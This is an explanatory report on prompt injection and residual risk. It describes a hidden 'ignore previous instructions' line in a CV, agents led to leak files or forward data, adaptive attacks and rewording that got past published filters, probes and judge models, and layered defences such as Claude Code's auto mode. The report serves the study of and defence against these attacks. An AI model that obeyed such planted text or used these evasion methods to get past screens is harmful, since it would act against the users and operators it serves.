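# Can prompt injection be reduced to zero? Residual risk in language models and what it means for deployment

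## What is prompt injection, and what would "zero" mean?

Prompt injection is an attack that makes a language model follow instructions planted in text that it should only process. A language model is a program that generates a continuation of the text it is given. Companies build products by giving such a model their own instructions for a task, such as summarising a web page, answering a customer or scoring a job application. The attack comes in through untrusted content, meaning any text or image reaching the model that an attacker could have written or altered.

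*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), used the example of a recruitment assistant in December 2025 to explain prompt injection to security professionals. The recruiter's software tells a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements of a job, then pastes in the CV. One candidate has added a line in white text on a white page, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A human reader doesn't see the line, but the software extracts it with the rest of the text, and the model may act on it.

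Some job candidates do hide text in their résumés to influence screening software. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for such text. More than 90% of those contained no instruction, only hidden skill lists or invented experience. Zhang and colleagues count these as prompt injection, but under the narrower definition used here they are false data. Based on the paper's percentages, that leaves roughly 140 résumés with a hidden instruction, or one in 1,400.

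### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The CV attack is an indirect prompt injection, which arrives through a web page, email, file or tool result, so the attacker needs no direct access to the system. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. In his blog series *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term in 2022, gives the example of an app that translates English into French. A user tells it to rewrite the text in the speech of an 18th-century pirate instead, and it does. The distinction matters for working out who gets hurt, although *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) mentions it and then sets it aside. Someone who misdirects a translation app mostly affects their own session, while the victim of an indirect injection is usually a user who did nothing wrong.

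Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own rules, for instance to give out a recipe for napalm. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application joins trusted and untrusted text. The US standards agency NIST filed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in its January 2024 taxonomy of attacks, and Willison objected in *51 items tagged "promptinjection"*, a page of notes on his blog. Jailbreaking and prompt injection do overlap when a chatbot's safety rules are written in the developer's prompt, because a user who overrides them has done both.

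The distinction between the terms matters in practice for the many products that rely on an input screen, a filter or classifier that inspects content before the model acts on it and blocks, flags or rewrites it. Willison points out that a screen trained on jailbreaks may stop the napalm request but let through a request to search a mailbox for the latest sales figures and forward them to a stranger. The second request looks like ordinary work for an email assistant and is an attack only because of who wrote it.

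The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the application can do. An injection that makes a translation app talk like a pirate harms nobody. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a code shell. A tool call is the model's request for outside software to perform an action. If the recruitment assistant had access to a mailbox, an attacker could add a line to a CV to try to make it send the other candidates' details to an outside address.

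### One sequence of tokens

The attack is possible because the developer's instructions and the CV reach the model as one sequence, and every step processes both by the same mechanism. When the recruiter asks about a CV, the application joins three pieces of text end to end: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the recruiter's request, and the text of the CV. A tokeniser then splits the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with a number. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens". From this list of numbers, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the list, and runs the computation again on the longer list.

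Developers do mark where one piece of text ends and the next begins. In chat models, the provider's software wraps each piece in role tags, special markers that label it as system instructions, user text, the model's own output or a tool result. Outsiders normally cannot insert these tags. Model makers then train the model to give system instructions priority over the user's and to treat tool results as information rather than commands. But the tags enter the model as more tokens in the same list. Both the tags and the words of the CV shift the probabilities of what comes next, and nothing in the computation guarantees that the tags will have the larger effect.

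Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured the size of this effect. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the role of a piece of text from a model's internal activity. The training text was identical for every role and only the tags differed, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and tagged them as tool output. In all four models tested, the probes still assigned a probability of 76–88% to the messages being user text, and at most 20% to their being tool output. The way the text sounded mattered far more than its tag, and this affected the models' behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the planted command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most.

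Those four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), so the percentages may not carry over to the largest systems. Training does have some effect. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, ordinary planted commands succeeded in only 0–2% of attempts on every model but one. The researchers think the resistant models had mostly memorised what attacks look like and were not recognising where the text came from. If so, the resistance is weakest against attacks with unfamiliar wording.

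### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that also mixes commands with data. SQL is the language applications use to query databases. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security foundation, traces the flaw to developers who build a query by joining the user's input directly to the command. Suppose a form looks up an account by name, and someone enters `tom' or '1'='1`. The first quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 1 equals 1 for every row, the query can return every account.

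A parameterised query removes the flaw by fixing the command first. The developer writes it with a placeholder where the name should go, and passes in the input separately. The database then looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and presumably finds nobody. This works for any input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising them. Placeholders cannot stand for table or column names, so OWASP recommends checking those against a list of permitted values. Placeholders also don't stop an attacker from entering a valid value, such as another customer's account number, if the application allows the lookup.

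A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. David C lists the usual substitutes: detecting injection attempts, training the model to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, and marking for the model which part is data. In his view, all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

The task itself adds to the difficulty. A database can compare the name with stored names without interpreting it, but the recruitment assistant has to interpret the CV, and the CV's contents should affect the answer. A candidate who has led a team of forty should get a different score from one who has not. The developer wants the CV's facts, but not its commands, to influence the model, and both go through the same computation.

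### The confused deputy

David C therefore suggests comparing prompt injection to a "confused deputy" instead of to code injection. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a mishap at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed it to write to the billing file, and the billing information was lost.

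The compiler had the right to write to the billing file, but the user did not. Hardy argued that the compiler was acting on authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to keep them separate. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

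The recruitment assistant is a deputy in the same sense. It acts with the employer's authority (to read every CV, change a ranking, perhaps send invitations) while reading text that a candidate wrote. David C argues that the classical flaw can be fixed but that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be fixed because one piece of code wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model has no such separate pieces. When it generates a tool call, nothing in the call records whether the recruiter's request or a line in the CV caused it.

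He concludes that organisations should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a cure, and that some uses may not suit language models at all. At one point he writes that the risk can't be mitigated, and at another that there is "a good chance" it will never be mitigated in the way SQL injection was. His argument supports the weaker claim, because it rests on how current models work and is not a formal proof. The argument is about the model itself and leaves room for controls around it. He recommends what this report calls deterministic controls, which are rules enforced by ordinary software outside the model that give the same result for the same action every time.

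### Four meanings of zero

Someone who asks whether prompt injection can go to zero could mean any of four things:

- No success in a given test: an evaluator tries a set of attacks and none of them works.
- A zero success probability for every possible input: no text exists, tried or untried, that would ever make the attack work.
- No forbidden action possible: an injection may steer the model, but the system around it cannot carry out the actions on a stated list.
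- No harm: nobody ends up worse off because of what an attacker put in the content.

Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. They calculate it either per attempt or per scenario, counting a scenario as a success if at least one attempt succeeds. If they try each of ten doctored CVs ten times and each CV succeeds exactly once, the rate is 10% per attempt and 100% per scenario.

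A measured success rate of zero does not show that the true rate is zero. Suppose 100 planted instructions all fail, and each had the same independent chance $p$ of working. The probability of that result is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is still about 5% when $p$ is 3%. The test makes rates well above 3% implausible, but it cannot distinguish 1% from zero. Zhang and colleagues faced the same limit when they checked their own input screens. They inspected 100 résumés at random out of 61,151 that two detectors had both passed, and found no hidden text. They explicitly decline to claim that the detectors miss nothing, and rightly, since hidden text in 3% of the passed résumés would mean about 1,800 missed cases.

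That arithmetic also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by revising the attack after seeing how the system responds. Willison summarises an October 2025 study in which adaptive attacks got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates near zero were originally reported for most of them. So a recruitment assistant can score zero in a test and still approve a CV containing a reworded attack the next day. Zero in the second sense would rule that out, and a parameterised query achieves it within its limits. Testing more attacks can never establish it, because there are effectively unlimited ways to phrase an instruction.

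The third meaning applies to the whole system rather than the model alone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be "impossible" for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. For CV screening, one of their designs gives each CV to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and returns only a score or a few fixed fields such as years of experience. Another component then ranks the candidates from those values. A hidden line in a CV can still fool the copy that reads it, so the success probability is not zero. But the line cannot cause an email to be sent or lower a rival's score, because the copy has no tools and never sees the rival's CV.

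An instruction hidden in a CV can still raise that candidate's score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a particularly good-looking CV would have the same effect. That answer is fair if the list of forbidden actions covers only emails and other people's scores, but it is less comforting for the employer. If a recruiter reads the top CVs before inviting anyone, the trick wastes a few minutes. If invitations go out automatically, a better candidate may lose the interview, so the system can cause harm without performing a forbidden action.

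A prompt injection can succeed and do little harm. For example, a hidden line might make the assistant write its summary in pirate speech, which leaves the recruiter with an odd summary. Hidden text can also do harm when no injection succeeds. Most of the hidden text in real résumés is invented experience and concealed skill lists, which an assistant would still take in even if it never obeyed a planted instruction. Residual risk is the likelihood and size of harm that remain after all safeguards are in place, so it has to be judged against the fourth meaning of "zero". This assistant would still carry some residual risk even if prompt injection were reduced to zero.

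## Is the randomness of language models the cause?

People often explain prompt injection by saying that language models are probabilistic. OWASP's 2025 list of top risks for language-model applications, for example, cited the "stochastic influence" (randomness) in how models work as a reason to doubt that foolproof prevention exists. The August 2026 edition still ranks prompt injection first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

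Language models are "probabilistic" in two senses. First, the software running a model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, called sampling, so the same CV can get a different answer on a second reading. Second, the model learned its behaviour statistically. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the desired outputs become likely on a large set of examples. Nobody writes a rule such as "ignore commands inside a CV", so nothing guarantees that the model will ignore such commands in a CV unlike those it was trained on.

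In other software, randomness and errors often occur separately. A spam filter trained on old emails can classify the same email the same way every time and still let some spam through. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, often makes random choices, yet programmers can prove that it returns a correctly sorted list whatever those choices are. So randomness is neither necessary for this kind of failure nor enough to cause it.

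### How sampling works

The probabilities for the next token start out as scores. As the programming tutorial site Real Python explains, the software divides these scores by a number called the temperature before converting them. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the recruitment assistant has only two possible next tokens, "reject" with a score of 2 and "approve" with a score of 1. At temperature 1, it rejects the candidate 73% of the time. At 0.5 that rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. The scores can't be divided by zero, so at temperature zero the software takes the token with the highest score, and the assistant always rejects.

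Suppose a hidden line in the CV raises the score of "approve" to 3. At temperature 1 the attack succeeds 73% of the time, and at temperature zero it succeeds every time. A weaker line that raises the score only to 1.5 succeeds 38% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature zero. At temperature zero, each attack either always works or never does, so the attacker only needs to find one that works.

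Developers can also set a seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random draws. The same seed should give the same draws, but providers don't guarantee identical outputs. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide offers "(mostly) deterministic outputs", and the company's *Create chat completion* reference page now marks the seed setting as deprecated. Microsoft warns that longer outputs are generally less repeatable even with a seed. Real Python reports that customers can't choose temperature zero for Anthropic models released after Claude Opus 4.6, because the programming interface rejects any value except 1.0.

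### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

A model that always picks the highest-scoring token should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but hosted models often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

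A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Token scores therefore shift slightly with other people's traffic. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

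The company asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix makes the model slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. So a provider willing to accept slower responses can remove the randomness.

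### A deterministic model can still follow an injected instruction

Removing the randomness would not remove the vulnerability. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) tested attacks on agents with a memory, a store of notes for use in later tasks. The attacks planted instructions in the memory to change which tools the agent called. With GPT-5 mini, they succeeded 100% of the time at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. A model can therefore follow a planted instruction reliably even at temperature 0, where sampling is turned off, although attacks this strong can't show whether temperature matters for weaker ones.

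Evidence on weaker attacks comes from jailbreaking. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) put harmful requests to three small open models. The first answer was harmful about as often at temperature zero as at 0.7 or 1.0, and in two of the models slightly more often at zero. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also found little change in single-attempt success for one version of Llama 2, but a clearer rise with temperature for a smaller version. *The Great Pretender* (2026) argues that temperature matters a great deal, but its example of a jailbreak that succeeds 10% of the time at zero and 40% at 1 is hypothetical. Its complaint that most papers neither fix nor report the temperature is still fair, since the effect evidently varies by model.

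Temperature has a clearer effect on how success is spread across prompts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* found that more prompts had a measurable chance of working at higher temperatures. Similarly, the weaker line in the CV example never works at temperature zero but works on more than a third of readings at temperature 1. An attacker who can resubmit the same text therefore benefits from sampling. Temperature zero removes that benefit, but the attacker can still change the scores by rewording the text.

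Strictly speaking, sampling does rule out zero risk. The exponential in the formula is never zero, so at any temperature above zero every token keeps some probability, and so does every harmful tool call the model could write, even without an attack. Developers can exclude unlikely tokens with a setting such as OpenAI's top-p, where a value of 0.1 keeps only the tokens that make up the top 10% of the probability. But this doesn't help when the injected text has made the harmful token the most likely one.

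### What randomness does change

Randomness makes the flaw harder to test for. Suppose a doctored CV fools the assistant 30% of the time. A single test then has a 70% chance of missing the problem. If a developer edits the system prompt and reruns the attack once, an edit that did nothing has the same 70% chance of appearing to work.

Randomness also makes bug reports harder to confirm. If a researcher sends this CV to the vendor and an engineer tries it three times, there is a 34% chance that the attack fails every time and the report looks mistaken. Rarer outputs are even easier to miss. In the Feynman experiment, the "New York City" continuation appeared in 0.8% of runs, so someone who ran the prompt ten times would have about a 92% chance of never seeing it. If that continuation were a tool call that forwarded a mailbox, most testers would not know it existed.

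An attacker can also retry, often without extra work. In its system card (a safety and testing report) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic points out that one malicious text on a public web page could compromise any agent that processes it. If a thousand agents read the page, the attacker gets a thousand attempts after writing the text once.

### The chance of success over repeated attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, the same expression as for the test with 100 failures above. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

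$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, the attacker reaches even odds after 69 attempts.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and has since superseded, is a good worked example because the security firm Gray Swan tested it at several attempt counts. The attacks came from an arena where thousands of experts refine their methods against leading models. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, so they were much stronger than a typical planted instruction. They were classed as "very strong" in the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The measured rates below come from Willison (2025), *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The figures in brackets are what the formula predicts from each model's single-attempt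 rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (38%) | 63.0% (99%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% (53%) | 72.4% (over 99%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% (58%) | 85.6% (over 99%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% (74%) | 92.0% (over 99%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% (74%) | 87.8% (over 99%) |

Willison took the Opus 4.5 figures as a reason to design applications on the assumption that a motivated attacker will get through. That seems right, since the attack success rate rose from about one in twenty to nearly two in three with repeated attempts. Anthropic presented the results as progress, not a solution. Still, all five models resisted repeated attempts better than the formula predicts, and for Opus 4.5 the gap at 100 attempts is 36 percentage points.

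### Why the formula overshoots

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but 4.7% is an average over different attacks and scenarios. Suppose attacks always succeed in 5 scenarios out of 100 and never succeed in the other 95. The success rate is then 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a hundred, because the extra attempts only succeed in the same five scenarios. If each attempt instead had a 5% chance in every scenario, nearly all 100 scenarios would be broken after a hundred attempts at each. Real tests lie somewhere between these extremes. Attempts may also be less independent than they look, since attacks that rely on the same trick tend to fail together against a model trained to resist it.

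*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out the mathematics of repeated jailbreak attempts, using data on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average success rate over all prompts rose much more slowly, because a minority of prompts had tiny single-attempt success rates and needed many attempts to succeed. For those models, the average success rate after $k$ attempts, $S(k)$, roughly followed a power law, $-\log S(k) \approx ak^{-b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and type of attack. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt worked on it within the testing budget, so there was no such minority to slow the rise in the average.

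The same shortfall appears when attackers revise their attacks between attempts. In Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 4.5 without extended thinking (extra reasoning before answering), an adaptive attacker succeeded in 0.7% of cases with one attempt and 17.5% with 200. If the attempts were independent, the figure for 200 would be about 75%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th in a test on graphical interfaces without safeguards, where the formula gives practically 100%. An attacker who learns from failures should succeed more often than the formula predicts, so the differences between scenarios probably outweighed the effect of learning.

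### Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate

An average success rate can differ from the rate in every individual scenario. Suppose attacks had a 7.5% chance of success per attempt in 63% of Gray Swan's scenarios and could never succeed in the other 37%. The average chance of success on one attempt would be 4.7%, though no single scenario would have that risk. The expected success rates would rise to 34% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. All three figures are almost exactly what Gray Swan measured for Opus 4.5.

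But a different split fits equally well. If 61% of scenarios have a 7.7% chance per attempt and the other 39% have a 1 in 2,000 chance, the rates at one, ten and a hundred attempts are also 4.7%, 34% and 63%. At 1,000 attempts, the first split still gives 63% but the second gives 76%, and at 10,000 the second gives close to 100%. A power law drawn through the measured rates at ten and a hundred attempts gives about 82% at 1,000. Three averages aren't enough to tell which of these is right, and the difference matters a lot for a web page that thousands of agents will read.

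Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a better way to forecast how the average will grow. They estimate the single-attempt rate separately for each prompt, fit a distribution to those rates, and calculate the growth from that distribution. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent $b$, this cut the error in estimating it by roughly a factor of ten compared with fitting a curve to the averages. They still have to guess the shape of the distribution near zero, because 100 attempts usually aren't enough to distinguish a 1 in 2,000 chance from none.

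For an organisation deploying an agent, the average single-attempt rate of 4.7% therefore badly understates what a persistent attacker can do, but putting it into the formula overstates how many scenarios an attacker will succeed in. It is better to test each of the organisation's own scenarios separately, with as many attempts as an attacker could realistically make.

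## Why does input screening miss some attacks?

Many companies screen untrusted content before it reaches the model. These screens stop a lot of crude attacks, but they can miss an injected instruction that looks just like text that belongs in the document. A screen strict enough to stop all such text would also block a lot of ordinary content.

### How the screens work

The simplest screen searches incoming text for a list of phrases that attackers often use, such as a command to ignore previous instructions. This takes little compute and catches copied attacks, but a paraphrase gets through unless someone has added it to the list. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested lists of this kind on the actions that agents propose, rather than on the text they read. A list of 50 patterns missed 86% of 560 dangerous actions. A list of 174 patterns missed 13% overall, but 53%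 in an area it wasn't written for.

A trained classifier is a small model that learns from examples of attacks and ordinary text. It scores each document, and the software flags any that score above a chosen threshold. It can catch paraphrased attacks if they resemble the ones it was trained on. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on pairs of webpages that were identical except that one contained an injection. The pairing keeps the classifier from learning irrelevant differences, such as page topic. When given the pages' HTML, the classifier missed about 2% of attacks and flagged 1.35% of clean pages.

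Those figures probably make screening look more effective than it is. Most of the injections came from live websites, where the researchers found them using an existing classifier and a phrase list. They then kept only those confirmed by a vote among three large models, so the test leaves out injections that none of these tools recognised.

A company can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge whether a page contains an injection. Of the models Chen and colleagues prompted to do this, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored best overall. It missed 3–4% of attacks but flagged 14–15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 missed roughly a fifth of attacks but flagged only 4–5% of clean pages. The leading models cost between $19 and $181 per 1,000 pages, compared with 18 cents for the small classifier. The judging model also has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can include instructions aimed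 at it.

Running the check as a separate step seems to help. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while doing a task, the same model flagged the page when asked only to look for injections.

Probes, which the role-confusion experiments above also used, read a model's internal activity while it processes text. *BASIS* (2026) applies probes to the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the text, to predict whether an injection would work. The screen can then let through injections that would fail, which reduces false alarms. But attackers can shift internal activity as well. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained a probe to recognise harmful requests to a small, older model. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the probe scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time. But it blocked none of the jailbreaks that an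 attacker had optimised against it, because the optimised wording moved their scores into the harmless range.

Finally, an application can mark untrusted text as data. Spotlighting adds special markers that separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Neither method blocks anything, so both, like role tags, work only if the model follows them.

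### Rewording, context and format

Rewording works because screens are best at recognising explicit attacks. Chen and colleagues converted webpages from HTML to Markdown, a simpler text format, and checked that each injection survived intact. The share of attacks caught fell by 4 percentage points for explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions, and by 14–16 points for subtler types, such as text presented to the agent as the user's preferences.

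Missing context is a harder problem. A sentence may be an attack only because of who wrote it, as with the earlier request to forward sales figures. A screen that reads only the message has no information about who sent it or what the user asked for. Webpages also contain many legitimate instructions, including button labels and help text.

Input screening can miss attacks in new formats because a screen may handle the same content well in one form and badly in another. GPT-5.4 nano flagged about 90% of attacked pages and 39% of clean ones when it read a text outline of each page. When it read screenshots, it flagged 25% of attacked pages and 7% of clean ones. Language also matters, since the injection was in a different language from the surrounding page in 24% of Chen and colleagues' page pairs. Anthropic says its browser classifiers look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive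 interface elements, but a screen also has to cover each new way of presenting content to an agent.

### A million documents

Even a very accurate screen raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company screens a million documents and one in 10,000 is hostile. The screen detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless documents. Of the 100 hostile documents, it catches 99 and misses one. Of the 999,900 harmless ones, it flags about 5,000. The chance that a flagged document is really hostile is

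$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.005 \times 0.9999} \approx 1.9\%$$

So about one alarm in 50 is real. If checking an alarm takes one minute, the company's staff spend 85 hours finding 99 attacks. If the company instead blocks everything flagged, it also blocks 5,000 legitimate documents.

Chen and colleagues found something similar when they collected webpages using a deployed browser agent's classifier and phrase list. These flagged about 1.1 million distinct pages in just over a year, but a vote among three large models confirmed an injection in only 5.3% of them.

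The company can move the threshold to miss fewer attacks, but the screen will then flag more harmless documents. The table shows this tradeoff, assuming the scores of hostile and harmless documents follow two bell curves of equal width. The second row is the screen described above.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Attacks caught (of 100) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 35,000 | 99.9 | 0.3% |
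| 0.5% | 5,000 | 99 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 96.5 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 88 | 47% |

Raising the number of attacks caught from 99 to nearly 100 adds 30,000 false alarms. If about half the alarms are to be real, the screen will miss 12 attacks instead of one. A better screen improves all the results in the table, but there is still a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms as long as the scores for attacks and harmless inputs overlap.

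The table also treats the 100 attacks as fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker would rewrite the blocked ones and try again.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much this matters. It is the October 2025 study of 12 defences that Willison summarised, and its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences fall into four groups:

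- **Prompting:** Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt.
- **Training on known attacks:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- **Filters:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secret checks:** Data Sentinel and MELON.

Unlike ordinary screens, Data Sentinel and MELON test how content affects a model's behavior. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the document. If the model fails, the document has probably redirected it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call, the call must have come from the content, so MELON raises an alarm.

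Each attack repeatedly proposed some wording, scored the result, and kept and revised the best candidates. Either a language model or people did the revising. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a standard template. The adaptive attacker had up to 800 tries per scenario and counted as successful if any try worked.

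| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a defence. Nasr and colleagues explain that many successful attacks read like routine procedures and contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter couldn't flag them without also flagging legitimate text much more often.

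The defences performed far worse than originally claimed. MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Data Sentinel's developers reported almost no missed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, the two defences aimed only at jailbreaks.

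Human testers did even better than the software. More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they succeeded in every scenario, including 29 that the automated search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those 29. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could work on a scenario while the search ran once. The best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

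These attackers had advantages that real attackers may lack. For example, the automated search received the filter's confidence score after each try, while someone who plants text on a webpage usually gets no such feedback. Attackers can practise on a copy if the filter is public, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points to evidence that attacks often fail to carry over between open models and the leading commercial ones.

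A weak defence can still slow human attackers down. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of human submissions that worked from 11.1% to 0.4%. But in the PromptGuard challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with the filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). The study gives good reason to distrust claims of near-zero risk, but it doesn't show that screens are useless. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend filters against unsophisticated attacks.

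### Stronger screens and stronger attackers since

Other researchers have reached similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences with success rates above 50%. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes coding assistants that read a defence's source code, worked out its hidden prompts and wrote attacks tailored to it. This raised success rates by up to 50–60% against Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT. Chen and colleagues took injections from their collection that worked on at most 4% of tasks and let an attacking model revise them up to 63 times. Success rates rose to 31% against the most resistant of seven agents and 95% against the least resistant.

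Some newer defences have held out against the available attack tools, but it's hard to know how much that means. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method, tested its models against a published adaptive attack. In most set-ups the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper declines to count this as evidence of robustness, which seems right, because a better attacker might have managed a first success.

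The best sign of progress comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). In a side experiment, the team attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside safeguards switched on and broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using at most 25 tries each. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had broken every scenario against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically in about 13 tries. The model, the safeguards and the attacker all changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the screen alone. The team switched the outside safeguards off for its main experiments, where a stronger attacker still broke a third of scenarios on the most robust model.

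Screening can work much better when the software knows exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine set-ups in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model's prompt. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter presumably succeeded because it could compare each response with a secret it already held, without judging intent, but few injections produce a result as recognisable as a leaked secret.

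### Two layers in Claude Code's auto mode

Since no single screen is reliable, companies combine several. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve most commands, and they approved 93% of the requests, often without much attention. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, in which one layer checks what the agent reads and another checks what it does. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

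When the agent opens a file or webpage, a probe scans the content before the agent receives it. If the text looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and stick to the user's request, but doesn't block the text.

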